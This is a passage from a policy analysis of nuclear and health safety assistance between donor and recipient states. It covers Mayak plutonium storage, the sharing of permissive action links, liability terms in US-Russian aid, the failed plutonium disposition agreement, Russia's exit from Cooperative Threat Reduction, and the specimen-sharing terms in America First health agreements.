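NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) reports that the store held some 25 tonnes of plutonium by 2024 and describes the material as "pits", the cores of warheads. If that description is literal, Russia did not reshape them all after all. Russia had promised not to use the plutonium in weapons and had assigned it for disposal under a separate agreement with the United States, signed in 2000. Khomenko reported in *Russia Dumps US Nuclear Deal, Reclaims 34 Tons of Weapons-Grade Plutonium* that the Russian parliament voted to denounce that agreement in October 2025. The walls at Mayak still protect the plutonium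 from thieves, but any protection from the Russian government depended on promises that Russia could withdraw.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

The secrets at issue at Mayak were Russian. When a donor provides safety technology for the weapons themselves, both donor and recipient have secrets to protect.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. It guards against use by a thief or a disobedient officer. Other features of the weapon reduce the chance that a fire or a crash will set it off. The first American PALs, in the early 1960s, were fairly simple. Designers later built the lock more deeply into the weapon so that nobody could easily bypass it.

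An engineer who helps fit an advanced PAL to a foreign warhead has to learn something about how the warhead works. The recipient's engineers must understand the lock well enough to rely on and maintain it, which could teach them how to defeat the locks on the donor's own weapons.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that whether states manage to share such technology with rivals depends on how complex it is. A donor can pass on a simple idea by describing it, but a complex system also requires tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. To transfer it, engineers from the two countries must spend time on each other's problems, and they will do this only if they trust one another not to pry or plant anything. So when the technology is complex and the engineers hardly know each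 other, the transfer is likely to fail even if it would make both governments safer.

Ding used archival documents and interviews with people involved to compare four cases, all with the United States as the donor.

| Recipient and period | Technology | Ties between the engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Early PALs, fairly simple | Few | The United States disclosed the basic idea |
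| China, 1990–99 | Advanced PALs | Weak | No transfer |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Advanced PALs | Weak | No transfer of PALs; simpler help instead |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Methods for keeping warheads safe and secure | Strong | A long technical exchange |

**The Soviet Union.** In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links (PALs), for American nuclear weapons in Europe. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, since Americans would be among the victims of an unauthorised Soviet launch. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. A speech was enough because a competent weapons laboratory that knew such locks existed could design its own. Soviet engineers did develop their own controls, though it is hard to know how much the American hints helped.

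**China.** In the mid-1990s American weapons laboratories began exchanges with their Chinese counterparts on subjects such as the protection of nuclear material. Chinese specialists were interested in permissive action links (PALs), but the United States did not share the technology. In May 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges ended.

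**Pakistan.** Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of one. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in November 2007 that the Bush administration had considered sharing permissive action links (PALs) but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials also objected, because they suspected that American technology inside their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable them.

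This fear was difficult to answer. A PAL is meant to stop a weapon from working, so a hidden second code would be a small addition, and a buyer can hardly prove that a complicated device does not have one. The United States could have offered to let others examine the complete design, but the design was the secret it most wanted to keep.

Pakistan instead accepted roughly $100 million of simpler help over about six years, including helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training in the United States, none of which had to go inside a warhead. According to Sanger and Broad, Pakistan was often unwilling to show American officials where or how it used the equipment, because that could reveal the location of its weapons and its production of bomb fuel. Washington largely had to take Pakistan's word that security had improved. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons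 carry Pakistani-designed code locks.

The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites in early 1992, and their scientists were running joint physics experiments by 1993. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. It covered only unclassified information. Ding attributes the exchange's success to the trust scientists built before and during it.

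### Does trust between engineers explain the difference?

The Soviet case is the hardest to explain by relations between governments alone. The United States chose to share the idea of PALs within weeks of the Cuban missile crisis, when it had almost no contact with Soviet weapons engineers. But it shared only the idea, so the claim about complex technology rests on the contrast between Russia, where the exchange worked, and China and Pakistan, where it did not.

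Those three cases differ in other ways too. Russia in 1994 was a partner that the United States was already paying to dismantle weapons. Pakistan was under American sanctions for its nuclear tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Lawyers could argue about whether a lock counts as such help, but the restriction did not apply to Russia or China, which are both recognised powers. With four chosen cases and at least three plausible causes, the comparison can show how mistrust blocks a transfer but not how much of the outcome it explains.

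Whether China's ties were weak is also debatable. According to the American Foreign Service Association's *Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, the United States began helping China build a civilian nuclear safety regulator almost from nothing in 1981, and by the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years in America on training and research assignments. Ding could fairly reply that these ties involved reactor inspectors rather than weapons designers. If that difference matters, trust stays largely with the people who earned it, and a donor cannot count on good relations in one field to gain access in another.

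The Cox report makes it harder to treat the weak ties between American and Chinese laboratories as a separate cause. If the exchanges with China might have grown into the kind of relationship that the Russian laboratories had, then politics cut them off, and the weak ties were partly a result of bad relations between governments. The order of events in other cases also suggests that scientific ties depend on political relations. Siegfried Hecker writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that scientific cooperation with China followed the political opening of the early 1970s. Hecker directed Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, when its scientists first visited their Russian counterparts in 1992, which happened only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

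A cleaner test would be a case in which the engineers trust each other but their governments do not. Russia after 2014 comes close. Many of the specialists had worked together for two decades by then, yet Moscow ended most of the joint work on securing nuclear material. Trust between laboratories seems necessary for complex help, or at least very useful, but governments can still end the cooperation.

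Some cooperation usually survives. Brandt and Hecker (2023) record in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* that Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation worked with Chinese agencies on reducing nuclear risks from 2014 to 2020. In July 2026 American and Chinese experts met at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. NTI (2026), one of the organisers, says that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject and that it is trying to keep the experts talking. Such meetings help experts stay in touch, which by Ding's argument makes later cooperation easier. But they involve far less access than engineers working on each other's equipment would, and even the 2026 meeting needed a Chinese state centre as host.

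### Ways of helping without seeing everything

The exchange with Russia worked, within its limits, because the two sides kept to general concepts. Engineers can compare methods for analysing an accident, or for controlling who may approach a weapon, without describing any particular warhead. Each side then applies at home what it has learned. The donor never finds out how well the recipient has done this, so the approach suits a recipient that already has skilled engineers and its own reasons to be careful.

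A donor that wants to check can track the containers without examining their contents. Tags show whether a container is the one in the records, seals show whether anyone has opened it, and sensors record when it moves. At Mayak, American monitors could have used these to learn a good deal about whether plutonium had left the store, but nothing about where it came from. To prove that it came from weapons, they would have had to start monitoring where workers take the warheads apart, and Russia would not open that sort of place.

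Plutonium that has never been in a weapon is easier to inspect because it has no secret shape for an inspector to see. *Plutonium from last Russian production reactors* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2008) reports that the three reactors the United States offered to replace with coal-fired plants made 18 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium after 1994, which Russia kept at sites open to American monitoring. A donor can also decide that protecting material is enough. NNSA (2008) announced that, after a decade of work with the Russian nuclear agency, it had finished improving security at a different long-term store at Mayak, the largest it had completed anywhere.

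Engineers have also tried to give inspectors the answer they need without revealing the data behind it. An information barrier is a sealed instrument that measures an object and displays only a yes or a no, such as whether the object holds more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. American specialists demonstrated such equipment to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in August 2000. The equipment raises a new form of Pakistan's worry, because the host may suspect that it secretly records the measurements. The inspector may also suspect that someone has rigged it to display a yes. As a partial remedy, the two sides can agree on the design and make several identical copies. Each side then picks some at random to take apart, and they use one of the rest for the inspection.

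## Who pays if something goes wrong

Foreign engineers who work at a reactor or a plutonium store can cause an accident as well as prevent one, so governments try to agree beforehand on who would pay for the damage. This affects who wants control of the work, because a party that would have to compensate victims has more reason than one that would owe nothing to test the equipment, vet the staff and stop a job that looks dangerous. In Russia, the United States chose the contractors and much of the equipment but wanted Russia to pay for the contractors' mistakes.

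*Liability and Western Nonproliferation Assistance to Russia* (Brubaker and Spector, 2003) gives an example of what a donor fears. An accident at a Russian power reactor might do $50 million of uncompensated damage in the United States. If the United States had helped make the reactor safer and became liable for all the harm, it could owe many billions. In the invented example of the dangerous store, a much smaller risk would have ended the deal. A donor with full control expected to gain 4, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of having to pay a claim of 5,000 would cost it 5 on average.

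### What Russia promised in 1992

In the umbrella agreement, the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program*, Russia promised not to sue the US government, its contractors or their staff for damage to Russian state property or for the death or injury of Russian personnel. It also took responsibility for claims by third parties, such as a farmer downwind, over anything the Americans did "in the performance of official duty". American officials read this as an indemnity, a promise to cover claims that the Americans would otherwise have to meet. The two governments could consult about claims but did not have to. These duties had no time limit, so under the agreement's terms they continued after it expired in 2013.

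Donors could argue that this was fair because Russia would have been liable for an accident at its own plant anyway, and aid that made an accident less likely reduced that risk. But Russia long insisted that its reactors were safe, and it thought the Americans exaggerated the danger to its nuclear material. On that view, the aid added to Russia's risk by bringing strangers and unfamiliar equipment into a plant that was already safe.

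The contractors had more at stake than the donor governments, relative to what they could earn. Brubaker and Spector cite an estimate that a repeat of Chernobyl could cost up to $100 billion. Under ordinary law, victims can sue anyone who had a part in an accident, and a court may hold a minor supplier liable for the whole sum. Companies took this seriously enough to turn down work:

- General Electric withdrew from an international project to build reactors in North Korea after members of Congress objected to a US government indemnity.
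- The US government indemnified several of its national laboratories for work in Russia but not purely private firms, many of which then declined to take part in some Energy Department programmes.
- Western European firms refused to give Russian recipients the reports and recommendations they had written with European Union aid money, in case someone later sued over the advice.

Because of liability, Pentagon officials and their contractors also tried to leave the most dangerous jobs, such as dismantling nuclear submarines, to Russian companies.

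### Russia's objection

The 1992 agreement had no exception for deliberate harm. The phrase about official duty might have let Russia refuse a third party's claim over sabotage, but Russia's promise not to sue for damage to its own property had no such limit. If an American contractor's employee had deliberately wrecked a Russian building, Russia would apparently have had no claim against him. Such sabotage was unlikely, but a government could hardly defend the term in public.

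Honest mistakes were a more realistic worry. In 1995 the United States supplied Russia with flawed software for tracking nuclear material. Russia often obtained the right to certify Western equipment before using it, but certification offers little protection against a fault that the supplier has not found.

Russia's parliament, the Duma, never ratified the umbrella agreement during these years. It took effect when it was signed in 1992, and from 1999 the two governments applied its extension provisionally. The National Academies' *Legal Obstacles and Opportunities*, written by a joint American and Russian committee, urged the Duma to ratify the agreement as a first practical step. Until then, the United States was relying on a promise of unlimited payment that the Russian legislature had not approved.

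Neither government was consistent about the terms it would accept. In a 1993 agreement on reactor safety, the United States let Russia exclude individuals' "premeditated actions", and it accepted similar language in two 1998 agreements. Russia accepted the umbrella terms again in 1999 for the protection of nuclear material and in March 2003 for the closure of its plutonium-producing reactors.

### The lapses of 2003

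The dispute over liability did the most damage to a plan to dispose of plutonium. In the 2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. They planned to turn most of it into mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium, and burn it in power reactors. They could not agree on liability, so they left it to a later protocol.

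A separate 1998 agreement covered the research for this work. When it expired on 24 July 2003, the Bush administration refused to renew it without stronger protection from liability. It took the same position on the agreement for the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which helped Russian weapons scientists find civilian jobs. That agreement also expired in 2003. Bellona reported a provisional three-month extension of the research agreement, with officials judging new projects case by case. American departments seemed unsure what could continue. Arms Control Today reported that the Energy Department intended to continue existing Nuclear Cities projects, while a State Department spokeswoman said projects under the plutonium research agreement were on hold.

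The administration had a reasonable argument for asking for more than in 1998, because the next stage was a full-size fuel plant in Russia, where an accident could do far more harm. Nuclear Engineering International's *Plutonium disposition agreement lapses* explains that the research agreement had not adopted the umbrella terms because no construction was planned under it.

Russian and American sources told Bellona that John Bolton, the under secretary of state in charge of the subject, was making demands Russia would never accept in order to end a programme he disliked. Most of these sources were anonymous, and the one named critic, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, opposed MOX. But Senator Pete Domenici, who had secured the programme's first $200 million, also blamed "opposition from within our own government" for the delay. His complaint is good evidence that some of the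 resistance was American, though it does not show what Bolton intended.

By the spring of 2005, the Energy Department still could not start building the Russian plant and had moved the plant's tentative completion date to 2010, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Near Liability Accord*. Work on a matching plant in the United States was also on hold because the two countries planned to proceed in parallel.

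### The terms that European donors accepted

European governments also disagreed with Russia over a programme to clean up spent submarine fuel and radioactive waste in the country's north-west. Talks on this Multilateral Nuclear Environmental Programme (MNEPR) broke down in June 2001 over tax and the words "hold harmless and indemnify". By December the Western side had dropped "hold harmless". In February 2003 Bolton proposed terms like those of the umbrella agreement, but every other party rejected them.

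The negotiators got around the disagreement by moving liability into a separate document. On 21 May 2003, in Stockholm, they concluded the *Framework agreement on a Multilateral Nuclear Environmental Programme in the Russian Federation* (2003), whose parties include the United States. Nine European governments, the European Community and Euratom also agreed liability terms with Russia in the *Protocol on Claims, Legal Proceedings and Indemnification*. The United States did not join the protocol and kept the umbrella terms for its own projects. The protocol applied provisionally from the day of signature and came fully into force in April 2004.

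The United States moved more slowly towards similar terms. It offered Russia a compromise early in 2005, and the two sides reached an agreement in principle that July. Russian officials then took more than a year to clear the text, and the governments signed the *Protocol to the Agreement* on 15 September 2006. The protocol applied only to plutonium disposal.

| Clause | Umbrella agreement, 1992 | MNEPR protocol, 2003 | Plutonium protocol, 2006 |
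|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's own losses | Russia will not sue over its property or its personnel | Russia will not sue over loss or damage of any kind | The same as in 2003 |
| Claims by third parties | Russia is responsible if the claim arises from official duties | Russia pays for the defence and the damages, but only for nuclear damage from an incident in Russia | The same as in 2003 |
| Deliberate harm | No exception | An individual who meant to do harm loses protection | The same, but only after written notice and up to 90 days of talks |
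| Contracts | Russia may bring contractual claims | Russia may enforce a contract's express terms | The same as in 2003 |
| Disputes | The governments may consult | Donors and contractors may go to binding arbitration after 90 days | The governments must consult if either asks; no arbitration |
| Immunity from lawsuits | Not mentioned | Russia and the donors keep theirs | Both governments keep theirs |
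| Work in the donor's country | Not covered | Not covered | The United States makes a matching promise not to sue Russia |

The two later texts gave donors less protection against ordinary accidents. Under the 1992 terms, Russia had to take responsibility if an American contractor's lorry ran over a pedestrian on the way to a site. The later texts did not require this, because the injury had nothing to do with radiation.

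But the European donors also gained a protection that the Americans never had. The MNEPR protocol required Russia to confirm its promise in a letter to any contractor that asked for one, and the contractor could take a dispute about the letter to arbitrators in Stockholm. A company could find this more useful than a broader promise between governments that it had no clear way to enforce. European suppliers had been asking for such letters since the 1990s.

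The 2003 and 2006 protocols also differ over who decides whether harm was deliberate. A European donor or contractor that disagreed with Russia could take the question to an arbitrator. Under the American protocol, Russia had to name the employee, describe what he had done and explain why it thought he had meant to do harm. If 90 days of talks produced no agreement, Russia's view prevailed and the employee lost his protection. The United States did limit the consequences. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Sign Plutonium Accord* notes that neither the government nor the employee's company would be liable for what he did. He also kept any diplomatic immunity he had.

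### Whether Russia could have paid

The promises had value only if Russia could pay. Brubaker and Spector imagine an explosion on a submarine that Russia is dismantling with American help. Victims sue for $500 million, a court orders the American contractor to pay most of it, and Russia has to reimburse the company. At the time, Russia was receiving about $400 million a year through Cooperative Threat Reduction. Reimbursing the company would mean either handing back a year's aid or more, or showing that Russia had never needed the money. If Russia instead said it could not pay or claimed immunity, the United States could do little. Brubaker and Spector add that an American court might refuse to enforce the promise, on the ground that Russia had been too weak to bargain when it made the promise.

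A group of Russian insurers offered cover of up to $80 million. By comparison, American reactor operators had about $9.5 billion available under US law. Each operator had to buy $300 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident they would all contribute up to $88.1 million per reactor to a common pool.

Brubaker and Spector proposed a similar pool for Russia. Russia would cover roughly the first $400 million of damage, and 20 to 30 donor states would share the rest. Each donor would pay an average of $3.3 million to $5 million for every $100 million of claims, and only after an accident. This would give donors a direct financial interest in the quality of their own work. But they would also accept part of the risk they had spent a decade trying to avoid, which may be why the idea was hard to sell.

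The National Academies' committee preferred an existing treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage. Under the treaty, all claims go against the plant's operator in the courts of the country where the accident happened, and other member states contribute money after a large accident. This would have protected contractors at civilian reactors but not at military sites, where much of the American work took place, so the committee wanted Russia to pass its own law covering those sites.

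### What happened to the 34 tonnes

The liability protocol did not get construction started. By the time the two governments signed it, the House of Representatives had voted to cut $320 million from the American MOX programme. David Hobson, the Republican who led the effort, argued that Russia no longer wanted to use MOX. He was partly right. Russia still meant to burn its plutonium as MOX, but in fast reactors, which can also produce plutonium, instead of the light-water reactors in the original plan.

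The two governments accepted this change in a second protocol, in April 2010. Under the *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* (2010), Russia would use two fast reactors, the BN-600 and the BN-800, and run the BN-800 so that it consumed more plutonium than it made. The United States would use light-water reactors. Each country had to reach a disposal rate of at least 1.3 tonnes a year. At that rate, 34 tonnes would take about 26 years. The United States offered up to $400 million for the work in Russia but nothing towards building the BN-800. Each country needed the other's written consent to switch to any method other than burning the plutonium in reactors.

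Russia then made faster progress than the United States. The head of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, said it had built its fuel plant in two and a half years for a little over $200 million, and the BN-800 was running by 2016. Under the agreement, the American plant in South Carolina should also have been ready in 2016. Tabirian (2016), in *U.S.-Russian Plutonium Disposition Deal Collapses Under Weight of MOX Battle*, reports that the Energy Department expected its construction to cost $17 billion and finish in 2048, and the whole programme to cost $50 billion to $60 billion. The contractor said construction would cost about $10 billion and end in 2029.

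The Obama administration wanted to abandon the plant, dilute the plutonium and bury it at a waste site in New Mexico. Russian officials objected that the United States could dig it up again, and that the agreement did not allow burial. Lyman thought the plutonium would be harder to recover after burial than under the old plan, and that nobody could dig it up unobserved. He also said the Americans had tried to explain the new method, but the Russians would not negotiate until Congress had chosen it.

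On 3 October 2016 President Putin suspended the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, citing unfriendly American actions. To resume it, Russia wanted the United States to lift its sanctions, pay compensation for them, and reduce its forces in countries that had joined NATO since September 2000. On 27 October 2025 he signed a law that formally withdrew Russia from the agreement and ended the 2006 liability protocol (*Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement*, translated by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2025).

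Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* (2025) gives 2011 as the year the agreement took effect. IPFM disputes this in *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), because Russia never officially published its ratification law. If IPFM is right, the two countries only ever applied the agreement provisionally. IPFM also notes that Putin's 2016 decree barred any military use of the plutonium, and that the withdrawal law does not cancel this. The ban therefore seems to stand, though a new decree could revoke it.

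### How much of the failure liability explains

The dispute over liability clearly delayed the programme by about three years, from July 2003 to September 2006, but it explains much less of what happened later. Russia built its fuel plant itself, so it mattered far less who would pay for an American builder's mistakes there. The plant that failed was in South Carolina, and it failed because of its cost.

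The delay may have done some indirect harm. Congress lost interest while the negotiators argued, and an American plant begun in 2003 might have been too far along to abandon when relations with Russia worsened. But the later cost estimates were so high that an earlier start would probably have led to the same argument over cost, only sooner. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of the delay from the effect of the cost.

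Experts disagree about why Russia suspended the agreement. IPFM attributes the decision largely to the American change of method. Lyman called it retaliation for the collapse of talks on Syria and for worsening relations in general. The Russian conditions that Tabirian lists support Lyman, since they concern troops and sanctions, not plutonium. An observation by the analyst Pavel Podvig also supports Lyman. By suspending the agreement, Russia took away an argument from supporters of the South Carolina plant, who had been able to say that the United States was bound to finish it.

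The change of method still gave Russia some legal basis for complaint. In 2010 the United States had agreed to Russia's choice of reactors and given Russia a veto over burying the American plutonium. Two years after Russia annexed Crimea, MOX fuel had become too expensive, and the United States needed Russia's consent to use a cheaper method.

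## Why recipients refuse or leave

Resentment alone can't explain when a government stops taking a donor's money, because a government can resent the terms for years and keep accepting it. Russia argued with the United States over inspections and liability through the 1990s but still renewed the umbrella agreement in 1999 and 2006, before refusing to in 2012. Zimbabwe decided much faster on an American offer of $367 million for health. Its president ended the talks in December 2025, less than three weeks after Kenya became the first country to sign a similar agreement.

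### The break over Kosovo

When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999 over the conflict in Kosovo, Russia cut off contact with the United States. By then, an American manager of warhead security projects was telephoning Major General Vladimir Frolov every two weeks. Frolov belonged to the 12th Main Directorate, which looks after nuclear warheads for Russia's Ministry of Defence. In an account for the Stanley Center, an American peace and security foundation, the manager recalls assuring Frolov that the American side would continue the work. Frolov replied that Russia was cancelling senior meetings for three months and technical visits for one month, after which the visits could resume.

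The Russians had therefore set an end date for their protest. The manager told the Pentagon and the National Security Council this so that nobody in Washington would mistake the pause for a permanent break. In June the two governments extended the umbrella agreement for seven years.

The manager credits the recovery to relationships. In a little over four years he had led more than seven trips to meet the Russians, and other American teams had made about six. But Russia also had material reasons to resume. American spending on this work had grown from $3 million for the first project to more than $50 million a year, and the two sides were planning to secure the whole Russian warhead inventory. The Russian government had defaulted on its debts the previous August. NATO also stopped bombing in June. The telephone calls probably prevented a misunderstanding, but nobody can tell from this one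 case whether the relationships mattered more than the money.

Nonproliferation work also continued largely without interruption despite Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, while many other Russian-American security programmes stopped, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Cooperative Threat Reduction Beyond Nunn-Lugar and Ukraine* (2014).

### Russia's refusal in 2012

The umbrella agreement was due to expire in June 2013, and the United States offered to renew it on largely unchanged terms. On 10 October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement. Its officials said the American framework did not match their ideas about the form and basis of further cooperation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Reducing Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2012) quotes a Russian insider who called the agreement "thoroughly discriminating" and said it did not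 reflect how the world had changed since the 1990s.

Moscow proposed an equal partnership instead. Dvorkin, the retired Russian general, says the two countries would have used their joint experience to help third countries with nuclear security. Russia would have changed from a recipient to a donor. Dvorkin dates the proposal to Russia's "years of plenty", when its leaders were also announcing a larger role in the world.

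Some of the Russian complaints had merit, including those about liability and one-sided inspections. The Arms Control Association adds that many Russians felt their country had gained little money from the programme because it relied heavily on foreign contractors. Dvorkin rejects the harsher charge that the Americans used the programme to disarm Russia, pointing out that it eliminated only missiles near the end of their extended service lives.

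During the months of talks that followed, managers delayed or halted many projects because they did not know what would replace the agreement. On 14 June 2013 the two governments signed a protocol that moved the remaining American projects under the MNEPR framework, which European donors had been using for a decade.

| Area of work | Arrangement after June 2013 |
|---|---|
| Dismantling and securing Soviet-era missiles and bombers | Russia's Ministry of Defence does the work alone and pays for it |
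| Chemical and biological weapons | No American role |
| Nuclear and radiological material outside the Ministry of Defence | American help may continue |
| Spent reactor fuel, research reactors that use weapons-grade uranium, customs controls | American help may continue |

Critics in arms control circles thought this left almost nothing of the original programme, but the Arms Control Association considered the loss smaller than it looked. Russia had already scrapped most of its Soviet-era strategic forces and destroyed nearly three-quarters of its declared chemical weapons, and American inspectors still visited its nuclear forces under the New START treaty. Losing the work on biological weapons mattered less because Russia had let the Americans into few of the biological sites.

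### The end of the remaining work

For several months the narrower arrangement seemed to be working. In December 2013 the US Energy Department and Rosatom agreed to broaden cooperation between their research laboratories, and American officials were considering new projects. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the two countries started no more joint projects.

The U.S. Energy Department cancelled visits that American and Russian scientists had planned for 2014. That December, Russian officials told the Americans at a meeting in Moscow that Rosatom would no longer accept help with physical security at some sites that held sensitive nuclear material, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics*.

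In a January statement Rosatom blamed Washington for cancelling the visits and said that such work should not depend on the political climate. It offered to resume cooperation "strictly on the basis of equality, mutual benefit and respect". The statement was self-serving, but Congress was withdrawing too, so the scene in the hotel makes the ending look more one-sided than it was. The Energy Department had asked for $92.3 million for threat reduction in Russia in fiscal year 2015, and Congress gave it nothing. Congress also barred cooperation after that year unless it passed a new law, though it left some unspent money that could have paid to restart the work.

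Rose Gottemoeller, the American under secretary of state for arms control, could only hope that Russia would maintain its fences and cameras. Rosatom had promised to spend more on security, but the United States no longer had a programme through which it could verify this.

### Wealth, secrecy, status and Ukraine

Observers have offered four main explanations for Russia's exit: it had become rich enough to pay for the work, it wanted to protect its secrets, it resented being treated as an inferior, and it had fallen out with the West over Ukraine. The order of events helps in judging some of these explanations.

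| Date | Russia's position | Relations with the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Poor, soon after a default | Crisis over Kosovo | Short pause, then renewal |
| 2006 | Recovering strongly | Cooling | Renewal |
| 2008 | Much richer | Crisis over Georgia | Work continues |
| October 2012 | Rich | Disputes over Iran and Syria | Refusal to renew |
| December 2013 | Rich | Tense, before Crimea | Wider cooperation with Rosatom |
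| December 2014 | Richer than in the 1990s, under sanctions | Crisis over Ukraine | Most remaining security work ends |

The annexation of Crimea can't have caused Russia's refusal, which came 17 months earlier. It probably explains much of what happened in 2014, because the two sides had been expanding their work only a few months before. But a crisis alone was not enough, as the outcomes in 1999 and 2008 show. The annexation also affected the donor, because it made members of Congress reluctant to send money to Russia.

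Wealth made it easier for Russia to refuse, because once it could pay its own contractors, it no longer had to accept American controls that intruded on its sovereignty. But its economy was already recovering when it renewed the agreement in 2006, and it kept accepting help for Rosatom's sites after 2013, when it could have paid for that work too. Russia's wealth had also changed American attitudes. Congress had been asking Russia to take over more of the cost, and by 2013 the Pentagon was spending about as much outside the former Soviet Union as inside it, according to the Congressional Research Service. A donor that is already moving its money elsewhere is less likely to improve its offer.

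Secrecy best explains which projects ended first. The Ministry of Defence left in 2013 while Rosatom stayed, and the new protocol excluded biological weapons, where Russia had been most secretive. Secrecy explains the date poorly, because Russia also had warhead secrets in 1999 and still let the technical visits resume. The secrets may have become more valuable by 2013. Russia was replacing its Soviet missiles with new ones, and an American at a missile base might have seen weapons that Russia planned to keep for decades.

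Russians most often gave status as the reason for leaving the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) program. That reason also fits Russia's expulsion of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in September 2012, a month before Russia announced it would leave CTR, since USAID had no access to warheads. But status is an easy reason to give in public, and it can hide others. Fairer terms might not have solved the problem. Dvorkin notes that Russian officials made similar complaints about American monitors at the Votkinsk missile plant, even though the START I treaty gave both countries monitoring rights.

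Russia's wealth and status rose together, so this sequence of events can't separate their effects. A richer Russia needed the money less and had more reason to think it deserved an equal place. No one can know whether a better American offer in 2012 would have kept the Ministry of Defence in the programme. The ministry left even though the 2013 protocol relieved Russia of responsibility for every accident in American projects, so liability was probably not its main objection. The recent disputes over health aid provide a better test of whether wealth is necessary, because they include a poor state that refused a large sum.

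### Indonesia's flu viruses

The health disputes are largely about biological samples, which governments had argued over before. Laboratories around the world send influenza viruses to a network that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. The network tracks how the viruses change and prepares strains for vaccine makers. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, announced that it had stopped sending samples.

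Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. She objected that Indonesia gave its viruses away and would then have to buy the vaccine at a price it could not afford, if richer countries left any to buy. Withholding samples made it harder for everyone, including Indonesia, to notice if the virus was becoming more dangerous, but it also gave Indonesia leverage that it had never had as a customer.

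WHO's members negotiated for four years and adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. A vaccine maker that receives viruses from the network must now promise something in return, such as a share of its output in a pandemic. Manufacturers that use the network also help to fund it. The framework covers only influenza. WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the rules on sharing samples and benefits to a later annex.

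### What the United States offered in 2025

After dismantling USAID, the Trump administration chose to negotiate with one country at a time. It also withdrew from WHO in January 2026 (AP, 2026). In the opening letter of the State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "stop outbreaks before they reach our shores" and to promote American health products abroad. Protecting the donor's own population is the usual motive for safety assistance, but much of the money pays for treatment of HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. A government that objects to the terms on outbreaks therefore risks losing medicine its citizens already depend on.

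Each America First health agreement is a memorandum of understanding covering 2026 to 2030. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) describes how US funding falls over that period while the recipient pledges to spend more. By 8 October 2026, 36 countries had signed, most of them African. Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements* still counted 36 on 19 November.

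The United States has officially pledged more than $16.1 billion and the recipients $11.1 billion, according to *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership*, a US government release on allAfrica. The release misleadingly calls all of this new funding. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, calculates that the signatories will on average get 58 per cent less than the United States committed to them in fiscal year 2024. KFF also warns that a recipient's pledge may sometimes include money it was already spending.

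### The terms on samples and data

The U.S. Government's opening demand, set out in its *Template MoU AFGHS*, was that a country send samples and genetic data within five days of detecting a pathogen with epidemic potential, and do so for 25 years. Its separate *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) was a little milder, since the five days began only when the United States asked for a sample.

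Malawi did better than either. It signed the State Department's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2026) in January 2026, for seven years, and has seven days to respond to a request. Its other main terms are these:

- **Use of the samples.** The United States may pass them to as many as ten American companies or institutions to develop tests and treatments. It has to notify Malawi in writing when it does.
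- **Benefits.** If someone develops a product primarily from Malawi's samples, the United States will put Malawi's request directly behind its own domestic need. It will make "best efforts" to keep the price at or below what it pays itself. The priority depends on available funds and American law.
- **Penalty.** If Malawi does not send samples, the United States may change or end its health aid.
- **Exit.** Malawi can give a year's notice only when the main health memorandum is no longer in force. The United States may go on using the samples it already has.
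- **Other treaties.** Malawi's participation in any multilateral sharing scheme must not get in the way of its duties under this agreement.

At least nine African countries have signed specimen agreements, according to *Zambia Will Sign $3.6 Billion Health Plan With US* (Zimba and Imray, 2026). The exact number is hard to establish because the State Department has published the texts inconsistently. The table in Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* shows that the department reported further agreements with Uganda and Ethiopia to Congress without disclosing their contents. In March 2026 the department posted five of the main health memoranda online and took them down days later, according to *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

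### Who signed and who refused

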